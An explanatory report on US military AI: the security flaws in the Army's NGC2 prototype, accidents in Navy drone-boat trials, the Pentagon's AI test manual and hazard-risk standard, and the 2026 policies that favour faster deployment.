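The Army is developing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to give commanders and soldiers a shared, up-to-date picture of the battlefield. They use it to track units, plan operations, control drones and pass on orders to fire. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, divides the network into four layers. Radios and satellite links carry the data, an infrastructure layer provides computers and storage, and a data layer gives all applications a common source of information. The top layer is the applications, such as maps and planning tools.

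The AI and machine-learning services are mainly in the data layer, where they help analyse and share tactical information, though some applications also use AI. The data layer made up $140 million of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for the network in fiscal year 2026, or about 4%. Most of the network is therefore ordinary radios, computers and software. But the AI depends on them, because a tool that recommends which enemy guns to shell first can't make better recommendations than its position data allows.

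Anduril, a company that makes military drones and software, won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. The prototype is built around Lattice, Anduril's software for combining data and controlling machines. Lockheed Martin is building a second prototype for another division. Anduril said its version was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the company won the contract.

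### The memo of September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo about it on 5 September. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports the memo's main findings.

Any authorised user of the prototype could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance or job. Suppose 2,000 people have accounts, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen during a campaign. The chance that at least one is stolen is 86% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). A single stolen account would have exposed everything in the prototype. Limiting each account to 5% of the data would have limited the exposure from one theft to that 5%.

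The system also kept no record of what users did. If a spy copied the division's plans, investigators would not know which files were taken and might not even learn that there had been a spy. The Army can switch on logging later, but it can't recreate the missing records. No intrusion is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because one would have been hard to detect without those records.

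Finally, the network ran applications from other companies that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Many of those may be harmless, because a first scan often flags code that merely resembles a known mistake, and a person then has to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. Reviewing 600 findings at half an hour each would take 300 hours, or under two weeks for five people.

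Chiulli rated the risk "very high" because an enemy was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access". The flaws made each other worse, since an attacker who got in through an unchecked application could reach the rest of the network, where access wasn't limited, and the missing logs would hide the intrusion. The memo also warned of disloyal insiders and of classified data ending up where it shouldn't. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the memo's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

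These flaws could make the AI dangerous even though none of them was in an AI model. If an intruder changed the recorded positions of friendly troops in the data layer, a targeting tool could recommend firing on those troops even while working as its developers intended.

### What the Army and the companies said they had fixed

The memo became public on 1 October, when Breaking Defense reported that it had obtained a copy. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army's security process had helped it find the vulnerabilities quickly and mitigate them. On 3 October Garciga told Reuters that the Army and its vendors had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that probably only one application still had vulnerabilities.

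Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found any vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's claim may be true, but it hardly addresses the memo's concerns about who could see what on the combined system and about other companies' applications.

Garciga's timing is plausible for faulty code, because a small team could work through the findings quickly. Access limits are harder to set, because somebody has to decide what each user needs to see. The public statements give no date for the new access limits or for the start of logging, and the Army doesn't seem to have published a second assessment that would confirm either.

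The flaws came to light because it was somebody's job to look for them. As the authorising official, Chiulli could presumably have refused to let the prototype run, but testing continued. On 16 September, 11 days after the memo, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado used the prototype in a live-fire exercise. Anduril said that the soldiers fired 26 live missions with howitzers, and that those using the prototype fired within seconds while crews with older equipment struggled with delays.

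This is some evidence that the network was effective, although it comes from the seller. It doesn't show that the network was secure, because an intruder could copy data without delaying a shot. It is also unclear how many of the flaws remained that day. No injuries are known from the trial, but connecting live artillery to a network that keeps no record of its users' actions is risky. If a wrong coordinate had sent a shell outside the range, investigators might not have been able to tell who had entered it.

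Later, more demanding exercises revealed other faults. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 the guns received orders through the network while on the move, but one component couldn't handle some of the firing orders, apparently because they were too specific. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the software was "not quite ready" for an operation that complex.

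### The drone boats

The Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without a human controlling each one. In a Reuters report, Jeans contrasts them with Ukraine's drone boats, which are mostly remote-controlled and cost around $250,000 each. The American boats can cost a few million dollars each. Their trials often combine one company's boat with another's control software.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. Some boats rejected commands and automatically went into idle, according to a Wall Street Journal excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. Crews spent the night towing them to shore and didn't finish until 9 a.m.

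A group of idle boats is a hazard to everyone nearby, especially at night, as were the taxis that waited for answers during San Francisco's power cut. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors wrote that there had been continuous safety and security violations and that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration at once.

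On 23 June, in a separate test off California, a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy ended the test early and called the Coast Guard and harbour patrol for help. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

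Some weeks later, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. One was BlackSea's, and the other came from its competitor Saronic.

### Software, communications or people

These accidents could have several causes, and each needs a different fix. Autonomy software is at fault if it makes a bad decision from good information, such as steering into a boat that its sensors have detected. A communications fault means a command arrives late or not at all. In an integration fault, two products each work as intended but don't work together. For example, a boat might shut down unless it gets a signal every second, while another company's software sends one every two seconds. A person can also press the wrong button.

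| Trial | Autonomy software | Communications or integration | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats stop, May | Anduril acknowledged a software fault | Boats rejected commands | Sailors blamed poor guidance from company staff |
| Capsizing, June | No bad navigation decision reported | Breakdown between the boat's systems and outside software | Probably an accidental command |
| Collision, July | Unclear whether the second boat detected the first | Breakdown between the boats' systems and outside software | Reported, but not described |

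The entries for June and July rely mostly on one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who told Jeans that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) traces the capsizing to an accidental command that turned the engine on.

The evidence points more to problems with the connections between systems than to an AI that chose a bad course. In May, the sailors wanted the software's configuration corrected, which also suggests a problem with its setup. But the collision may also have involved a failure of autonomy, because a boat that can navigate on its own ought to avoid a stationary object, whatever made it stop.

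A mechanical safeguard could have prevented the capsizing, whether a careless operator or faulty software caused it. If the crew had been required to disconnect the engine before attaching a towline, neither could have started the engine.

### Design, luck and the power to stop

The exercise in May was a reasonable way to look for integration faults, which may appear only when many boats and systems operate together. The sailors' report was also routine, so the Navy had a way to record what went wrong. The capsizing was different because, as far as anyone has reported, nobody was testing whether a boat under tow would start its engine. When it did, the captain was close enough to get hurt and was lucky to escape serious injury.

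The collision put less at risk because both boats were uncrewed. But a boat that can hit another drone at speed could also hit a support vessel. A safe trial therefore needs a wide distance between the drones and any crew, and a separate radio link that can cut the engines even if the main software has failed.

The Navy ended a test in June, so somebody had the power to do that. It is less clear whether the four sailors could have stopped the May exercise or could only write about it afterwards. The Navy held the July trial within weeks of the capsizing. The May warning concerned Anduril's software, and no public evidence connects that software with the two later accidents, so it would be unfair to say the Navy could have prevented them by listening to the sailors.

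After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. The company supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The Pentagon didn't explain the decision, and L3Harris said it stood behind its product, so the pause alone doesn't show that its software was to blame. The Navy office that bought the boats came under review after a series of setbacks.

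### The developers' reply

Anduril answered the press reports by saying "we do fail … a lot". According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year. It argued that large exercises combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. It had fixed the boats' software before testing resumed, and the Army network's vulnerabilities within weeks. It argued that an 85% solution today is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people look for ways to knock down a company that disrupts an industry.

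The basic argument is right, because developers learn little from a trial that can't fail, and it is much better for a boat to stall off the California coast than in the Taiwan Strait during a war. The Army memo, for example, gave the Army and its vendors a chance to fix the flaws before combat units depended on the network.

The thousands of tests are weaker evidence than they sound. Many may have involved a single product under the company's control, but the boats failed when several organisations' systems had to work together. Developers also need many trials to show that they have fixed a rare fault. If a fault strands the boats in one large exercise in ten, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five exercises in a row will go well even if the fault remains. It would take 29 successful exercises in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Thirty boats in one exercise don't count as 30 independent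 trials if they all have the same faulty configuration.

Anduril also said it had dealt with the memo's concerns as part of the "normal process" of development. But Chiulli had complained that people were adding capabilities without a process. Both may be right, since the security review could have worked even though the checks before it failed. Still, it is much better to keep unchecked applications off the network than to find their flaws in a review.

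Whether an 85% solution is good enough depends on what is missing. Soldiers can manage without a convenient map feature, but they can't easily compensate for a network that shows every secret to every user. The drone boats lacked, among other things, protection for the people working around them. Engineers didn't need to attach a crewed boat to a drone boat to learn that its engine might start unexpectedly.

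The reply also depends on the trials coming before real use, which was only partly true for the boats. Navy Leaders' *US Navy Chief Watches GARC USV Demonstration* (2025) reports that two Navy squadrons were already using BlackSea's 16-foot boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, and had recently used it in operations. BlackSea was producing dozens a month. A fault that appeared in the July trial could also have affected boats already in service.

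### What had changed by late 2026

The Army network's security has changed in ways that match the memo. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application now undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining the network, and that the Army excludes vendors who can't meet its security requirements. Security teams also keep scanning applications in use. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The prototype in the memo probably could not have done this, because nobody could see what its users were doing.

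Automatic isolation is also risky, because if the software wrongly isolates the application that carries firing orders, the guns stop receiving orders, just as they would in a successful attack.

The network had also grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. If each application exchanged data directly with every other, testers would have 780 pairs to check (40 × 39 ÷ 2). With a common data layer, they only need to check that each of the 40 works with that layer. But a fault or an intruder in the data layer can affect every application.

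An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to change this, and soldiers now log in once while other security checks run in the background. This is probably safer in practice than requiring repeated logins that tired soldiers would try to get around, although an enemy who captures an unlocked tablet may gain more from it.

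In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used the network in a week-long simulated battle in the Mojave Desert. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of it because of connection problems. Others were still learning to use the tablets, so they kept whiteboard maps as a backup, which let a unit carry on with its mission when the network fails. In August, Ellis called the network "functional but not optimized" at a conference covered in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*.

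The memo does not seem to have slowed the programme, whose second field test began about a month later, in October 2025. In September 2026, the Texas-based III Armored Corps became the first unit to give up an older network for the prototype (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The next month, Anduril won a five-year Army contract worth up to $1.8 billion (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The Army also gave nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

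The schedule looks uncertain, mainly because of money. Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Scale NGC2 Across The Force Within Next 30 Months* reported the 30-month goal in October 2025, which implied a date around April 2028. GAO later described a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps with all four layers by the end of fiscal year 2032. GAO describes the 30-month plan as replacing older equipment in only two of those layers, so the later date isn't necessarily a delay.

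Even the later date may be too early. The Army's rough annual budget covers two units a year, so after the 4th Infantry Division the other 14 would take seven years, until about the end of fiscal year 2033. GAO found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule beyond 2027 nor an estimate of the total cost. In October 2026, the head of the Army formation responsible for fielding the network said the timing depended on available resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

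Much less is known about the boats. Anduril says it fixed the fault from May 2025, but the Navy does not seem to have published new rules for towing drone boats or for keeping crews away from them. The Navy still uses Lattice. Seapower's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a company press release, reports that Lattice passed a sonar contact to a Navy operator, who could then decide what to do. Tracking an object for a human operator is a different job from steering 30 boats, so this success is little evidence that the earlier problem is gone. An exercise with as many boats as in May 2025, and a published count of how many carried out their commands, would be much better evidence.

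## How the Pentagon's test manual assesses risk to users and missions

The Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on 9 December 2024. It sets out a common procedure for testing the AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the armed forces buy, including secret ones. This procedure should depend less on luck than the Navy's drone-boat trials did. The manual adds to DoD Instruction 5000.98, which contains the general rules for operational tests.

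The manual is only 25 pages long. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), for example, covers the tests that engineers run while a system is in development.

### How testers find the risks

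Testers begin with a mission-based risk assessment, in which they establish what the unit has to accomplish and identify which system faults would prevent it. They then concentrate the trials on those faults. The Department of Defense also requires an assessment of how much independent testing the next decision needs, given the existing data. A model that sorts photographs of worn engine parts may need few independent trials, because a mechanic looks at every part anyway. A model that warns a convoy about hostile vehicles needs many more, because its errors can kill people.

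Testers can find the faults by breaking the mission into steps. The convoy chooses a route, scans the vehicles on it, checks each alarm, decides whether to stop, shoot or drive on, and delivers its supplies. At each step, testers ask what would happen if the model's output were wrong, late or missing. This also reveals risks other than injury, such as a late delivery.

Hazard analysis instead starts from possible injuries and damage. *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's safety standard, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury or damage. Analysts examine the hardware, the software, the connections between them and the people who use them, and study accidents with similar systems. They could have found the Navy's towing problem this way. For the convoy, one hazard is that the crew keeps relying on the model after dust has covered the lens.

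Both methods can miss weaknesses that only an opponent would look for. A red team searches for these by attacking the system, as in DARPA's SABER programme.

### Test data the developer never sees

Developers train a model on one set of data and tune its settings on another. A third set, which they share with the testers, lets both groups measure the finished model in the same way. The manual also requires an independent test set, which the developers never see and which contains no examples from the other three.

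Even honest developers can get misleading results from a test set they have seen. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the convoy model, all with a true recall of 0.80 but with unrelated errors, and tests each on 100 hostile vehicles. By luck alone, the best version will typically score about 0.87. If the company reports that score, it will overstate the version's recall by about seven percentage points. A test on new vehicles would give a score of about 0.80.

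The independent set must include faulty inputs and conditions unlike those in the training data. It uses existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. This makes the tests relevant to the wars planners expect, but planners won't ask for pictures of tanks in snow if they don't expect snow. The manual therefore calls for the set to grow over time. New examples also help because developers learn something about the old ones each time testers report a failure.

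To check that the sets don't overlap, testers need to see the training data. The programme manager has to secure access to it, preferably in the contract, since a company has little reason to hand over its data after signing.

### From the model to the unit

The manual lists what tests of the model alone may include and what tests of the complete system must include. The emphasis on the complete system is sensible because, as the think tank CNAS (2025) points out, technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. But tests of the model alone require few resources and can reveal problems early. For example, training twice on the same data can produce two different models, so a good result for one doesn't guarantee a good result for the other.

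Testers then run the model on the computers it will use in the field. Engineers may have to compress the model to fit a vehicle's computer, and compression can change its output.

In the next tests, which include the users, testers evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. For the convoy, testers could gradually degrade the camera's picture without telling the crew, then measure how long the crew takes to stop trusting the model. If 12 of 20 crews notice in time, the best estimate of the share of crews that would do so is 60%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The manual doesn't set a pass mark, so somebody has to decide beforehand what share is good enough.

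The Pentagon classes attack tests as live-fire testing, which also includes shooting at vehicles to see what they survive. For AI systems, these tests must include poisoned data, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", which means questioning a system to obtain information. This requirement is demanding because SABER is still investigating how well such attacks work in the field.

Testers must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors. If the model misses a hostile vehicle on an open road, the crew may still have time to react, but missing one beside a fuel depot could lead to the convoy's destruction.

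Finally, test organisations have to support monitoring after the system enters service. The manual mentions automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update introduced the fault, as with Waymo's school-bus problem. It probably won't help the convoy in dust, because the earlier version was trained on the same clear pictures. The crew needs a safer mode, such as relying on human observers.

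Monitoring software can detect a change in conditions without data on which alarms are correct. If a model that normally raises about 58 alarms on a route suddenly raises 104, either the road has become more dangerous or the model is performing worse, and either is a good reason to tell the crew.

### Severity, probability and who accepts the risk

MIL-STD-882E assigns each hazard a risk level based on the severity of the possible accident and its probability. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or irreversible significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is "negligible" if it could cause no more than an injury that causes no lost working day, minimal environmental damage and a loss below $100,000. Probability ranges from "frequent", meaning likely to occur often in the life of an item, to "improbable", which generally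 means less than one in a million.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers then try to reduce the risk, ideally by changing the design to remove the hazard. The next best options are design changes that make an accident less likely or less severe, then devices that interrupt it, then warnings. Training and written procedures come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone where an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

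The remaining risk is called residual risk, and a named official must accept it before the system exposes anyone to a known hazard, including during trials. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can normally accept low or medium risks, a more senior programme executive can accept serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official can accept high ones. Before an official accepts a serious or high risk, a users' representative of equal rank must formally agree. This check is useful because a programme manager has reasons to field the system on time, while the users' representative answers for the people it may injure.

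The level of risk determines who must sign off on it. If a hazard could kill someone, rating it "improbable" instead of "remote" lowers the risk from serious to medium, and the users' representative no longer has to agree. Programme staff may be tempted to choose "improbable" when there is little evidence.

The scale also doesn't distinguish between one death and 150, which both count as catastrophic. A late delivery that harms nobody doesn't count as an accident, although it may lose a battle. Analysts have to consider harm to the public, but nobody represents passing drivers when officials accept the risk.

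The standard dates from 2012, and GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version as current. In 2024, a working group was considering whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt a civilian one, according to slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association.

### Why the probability is hard to justify

Engineers can estimate a probability fairly well when they have years of accident records. Another NDIA presentation gives the example of the MRAP, an armoured truck built to survive mines. The US had 20,000 of them in the field and counted 751 rollovers from November 2007 to September 2012, 21 of which killed a total of 32 Americans. The presentation rates the probability as "occasional", but says this judgement is subjective and open to dispute.

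A new AI model has no such record, and records of an earlier version may be misleading because retraining can make a model fail on pictures it used to classify correctly. The MRAP truck, by contrast, changed little between 2008 and 2012. Copies of a model can also fail together, as Waymo's taxis did, while trucks usually roll over one at a time.

MIL-STD-882E acknowledges part of this problem. It describes the probability that a software function will fail as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out estimating it from historical data. Analysts instead decide how much scrutiny software needs by combining how severe an accident could be with how much control the software has. A program that fires a gun before anyone can intervene needs the most scrutiny. One that only gives an operator information needs less, if the operator can avoid an accident without that information.

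If the programme skips the required checks on the most critical software, it must record the risk as high. The programme manager then has to pay for the checks or prepare a formal request for someone to accept the risk. This is a good rule because it stops people from treating missing evidence as evidence of safety. But one of the checks is an analysis of the software's code, which reveals little about a learned model because the model's behaviour depends mostly on millions of numbers set during training. Tests of that behaviour therefore have to provide more of the evidence.

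A deliberate attack is even harder to put in a probability category. The standard covers unintentional harm, so enemy attacks largely fall outside it. How often they occur also depends on what the enemy decides. Two years without an attack may mean that the enemy can't carry one out, or that it is saving the method for the first day of a war. An attack that seemed remote can become frequent once the enemy learns that it works.

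Testers can estimate how often an attempted attack succeeds, what access and money it requires, and how quickly the unit can recover. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), issued under the Pentagon's new name, sets out a similar approach for cyberattacks. AFACPO's *MPM Update* lists its main steps, which include assessing the threat, mapping the points an attacker could reach and identifying the functions that matter most to the mission. This approach may exaggerate the danger of attacks that no enemy would bother with, but it doesn't require guessing an enemy's intentions.

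### Restricting the convoy's model to clear air

The convoy shows how testers can use results from different conditions to decide where a model should operate. Suppose that 80% of missions take place in clear air and 20% in dust. The model has a recall of 0.90 in clear air and 0.50 in dust. Human observers have a recall of 0.75 in both. With 10 hostile vehicles per mission:

average misses = sum over all conditions of (how often the condition occurs × 10 × (1 − recall))

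Observers alone miss an average of 2.5 vehicles per mission. The model alone misses an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8, although it misses twice as many as the observers do in dust. If the crew uses the model in clear air and observers in dust, the average falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5, or 1.3.

The last column of the table assumes false-alarm rates of 5% for the model in clear air, 10% for the model in dust, and 2% for observers, with 990 harmless vehicles per mission.

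| Who watches | Average misses | Misses if the enemy waits for dust | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers only | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 20 |
| Model only | 1.8 | 5.0 | about 59 |
| Model in clear air, observers in dust | 1.3 | 2.5 | about 44 |

Restricted use performs best because it gives the better result in each condition. If the army had compared only the averages of 2.5 and 1.8, it would have used the model everywhere and missed half the hostile vehicles on every dusty mission.

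An enemy who learns about the weakness will wait for dust. The model alone then misses five vehicles per mission, twice as many as the observers. It misses more than they do whenever over 37.5% of the hostile vehicles come in dust. With restricted use, waiting for dust still raises misses from 1.3 to 2.5, but the convoy is never worse off than it would be without the model. This is no longer true if the enemy can fool the model in clear air, for example with a printed pattern that the crew doesn't notice.

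Restricted use also depends on somebody switching the model off in time. If the crew fails to do so on one dusty mission in five, average misses rise from 1.3 to 1.4. A written rule against using the model in dust is the weakest kind of safeguard under MIL-STD-882E. Software that automatically hands over to the observers when the picture is unclear would be better, although it could also fail. The observers also need regular practice. If they lose their skills by relying on the model, and their recall in dust falls to 0.60, average misses rise to 1.6.

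The crew could instead have both the model and the observers watch every vehicle. If their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only about 0.45 vehicles per mission. But the crew would need as many observers as it would without the model, and automation bias could lead the observers to repeat the model's errors.

False alarms make the choice less clear. Restricted use is better than the model alone on both counts, so the choice is between restricted use and observers only. Restricted use avoids 1.2 misses per mission but adds about 24 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if one miss is worse than about 20 false alarms. If each false alarm takes only two minutes to check, this adds about 48 minutes per mission, which most commanders would probably accept to avoid an ambush.

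The answer may change if soldiers sometimes shoot at a vehicle because of a false alarm. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 false alarms. Soldiers would then fire on a harmless vehicle about once every 50 missions with observers only, and about once every 23 missions with restricted use. Restricted use would make the crew safer but put drivers of harmless vehicles in more than twice as much danger. The army could protect those drivers and still use the model by requiring an observer to confirm each alarm before anyone fires.

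The risk table in MIL-STD-882E is too coarse to help with this choice. If one missed vehicle in 100 carries out a deadly attack, over 300 missions there would be about 7.5 such attacks with observers only, 5.4 with the model only and 3.9 with restricted use. In each case a deadly attack would happen several times, so its probability level is "probable" and the risk is high. Restricted use would almost halve the number of attacks compared with observers only, but the risk category would stay the same.

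### How many trials a claim needs

The reasoning behind the drone boats' 29 exercises works for any failure rate. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below a certain limit, testers need enough trials that a system failing at that limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − failure rate)^(number of trials) ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
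|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

About 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing directly that a failure is "improbable" would take three million field trials, more than any army could run.

The claim applies only to the conditions in the trials. Suppose testers want to know how often the automatic switch fails to turn off the convoy's model in dust. If they run 300 missions in the usual mix of weather, only about 60 will be dusty. Even if the switch works on all 60, it could still fail almost 5% of the time in dust. Getting 300 dusty missions this way would take about 1,500 missions, so testers would have to create dust or simulate it. The manual calls for simulating rare and dangerous conditions, but someone must then check that the simulated dust affects the camera as real dust does.

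The trials must also be independent. Three hundred pictures taken on one road in one afternoon, with the same dust and light, may provide little more evidence than one trial. Updating the model also weakens the evidence from earlier trials. The Pentagon encourages testers to combine earlier data with new results, which is reasonable after a small change, but they have to check that the change didn't affect the behaviour they are measuring.

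Even 300 independent trials can't cover every combination of conditions. If six conditions, such as light, dust and road type, have four settings each, there are 4,096 combinations. Testers can cover every pair of settings in a few dozen missions, but may miss a fault that appears only when three particular settings occur together.

Requiring zero failures also makes it hard for good systems to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they plan for 473 trials from the start. They shouldn't add trials only after seeing a failure, because that makes it easier for a bad system to pass.

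Deciding where to use a model takes much less evidence than proving that its rare failures are very rare. Testing the model on about 100 hostile vehicles in dust, and the observers on another 100, would normally be enough to distinguish a recall of 0.50 from one of 0.75, if the vehicles come from enough different missions. An army that can't run enough tests to prove that rare failures are very rare can still find out where the model is worse than people and switch it off there.

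### Generative AI and the manual's current status

The manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models such as Claude, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The Pentagon intends to add both when test procedures mature. The manual's procedures therefore suit Maven's image detectors but don't cover the language model in the same software. The manual still requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

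The general instruction still applies to the excluded systems if the Pentagon buys them through its normal acquisition system, so typical users have to try them under realistic conditions. The excluded systems are exempt from the requirements specific to AI, such as independent test data and attacks on the model.

The exclusion has practical reasons. A summary of an intelligence file is harder to score than a detector's identification of a lorry, because two good summaries can differ in every sentence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so testing them once before deployment is not enough. But the gap is becoming more important. They note that in May 2026 the Pentagon went from allowing one company's most advanced models on its most highly classified networks to allowing those of eight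 companies.

Much of the manual's method would work for language models anyway. Testers could give analysts 300 target files, each with a planted error such as a school recorded as a naval base, and let them use the language model as they normally would. If the analysts caught every error, this would be good evidence that they miss fewer than 1% of such errors. The test wouldn't require a definition of a perfect summary or access to the company's training data.

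The Pentagon does not seem to have revised or replaced the manual. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, has entries up to April 2026 and lists no change to the general instruction since December 2024. But it doesn't list the manual, so it can't confirm that the manual is unchanged.

The office that wrote the manual has become much smaller. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered the office cut to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff to remove functions that the law doesn't require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office oversaw 173 programmes in May 2025 and that 90 later came off its list. Some had been cancelled or merged, and others were judged to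 no longer need oversight.

The armed services must still follow the manual for programmes no longer on the list, but the office no longer reviews exceptions to it. The smaller staff will probably also take longer to write procedures for generative AI.

The manual also relies on the Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit to evaluate whether a system meets the department's ethical principles, one of which is that people can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. At that time, the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its 10 positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

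Other test policies also have gaps. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely do not require early involvement of testers or regular feedback from users. One of these routes, the middle tier of acquisition, is meant for faster purchases. Staff at the test office told GAO they were concerned that the services could use it to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

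## The 2026 American policy of faster deployment

Most of the Pentagon's test rules are department policy, not law, so its leaders can waive them without asking Congress. In January 2026 they announced a board that can waive these rules when they slow the use of AI.

### The January strategy

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The strategy directs the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat delivery within 30 days as a primary criterion when they choose future models. GenAI.mil, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

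The new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Congress has put some test rules into law, including one that requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full production. But a language model that the Pentagon buys as a service is not a major weapons programme, so the board could probably waive most of the rules for testing it. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

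The strategy is ambiguous about testing. It orders officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself an obstacle. Hegseth used a similar list in a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* and called the barriers "operational risks".

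The leading projects must report every month on how fast they deploy. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps the mission. Usage is easy to count, but an analyst who accepts every wrong output adds as much to the count as one who checks carefully. Mission impact is a better measure but much harder to establish.

### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that defines robustness and AI security, on 5 June 2026. It rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on the same subject, and its associated guidance. That guidance included a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required testing and a written risk assessment for other high-impact uses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of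 adoption.

The White House's new memorandum still requires national security agencies to test and evaluate their AI systems. They must ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it. The memorandum doesn't state how much testing is enough, so the protection it gives users depends on the more detailed documents it orders.

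One of these is a revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since January 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the directive makes some senior officials responsible for overseeing how such weapons are developed, tested and used. The revision was due within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published it by early December, so the 2023 version presumably still applies.

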